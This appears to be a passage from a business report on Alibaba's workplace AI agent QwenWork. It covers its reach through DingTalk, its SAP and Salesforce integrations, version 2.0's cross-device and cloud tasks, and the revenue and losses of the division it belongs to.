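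Still, QwenWork's position shows how much DingTalk helped. QuestMobile found that only 0.84% of the combined users of DingTalk, WeCom and Feishu used all three apps. Most people stay with the app their employer chose, so an agent inside that app can easily reach them. Wukong had the same advantage in principle, but users initially needed an invitation, and its faults gave them little reason to return.

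Alibaba has since tried to make QwenWork useful beyond DingTalk. In September it announced work with SAP and Salesforce, whose software many companies use for finance, inventory and customer records. Version 2.0 syncs tasks across phone, computer and web, and cloud tasks continue after the user switches off the computer. In its November results, Alibaba said that companies in many industries had adopted QwenWork (程, 2026, *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*).

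Alibaba has not published QwenWork's revenue or profit. QwenWork belongs to a division that also includes the Qwen App and the lab that develops the models. The division's revenue was 4.4 billion yuan in the quarter ending in September, 51% more than a year earlier, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Its adjusted loss grew from 3.4 billion yuan to 10.5 billion. Alibaba attributed the increase to spending on AI and the cost of running models for the Qwen App, so the loss is weak evidence of whether QwenWork makes money.
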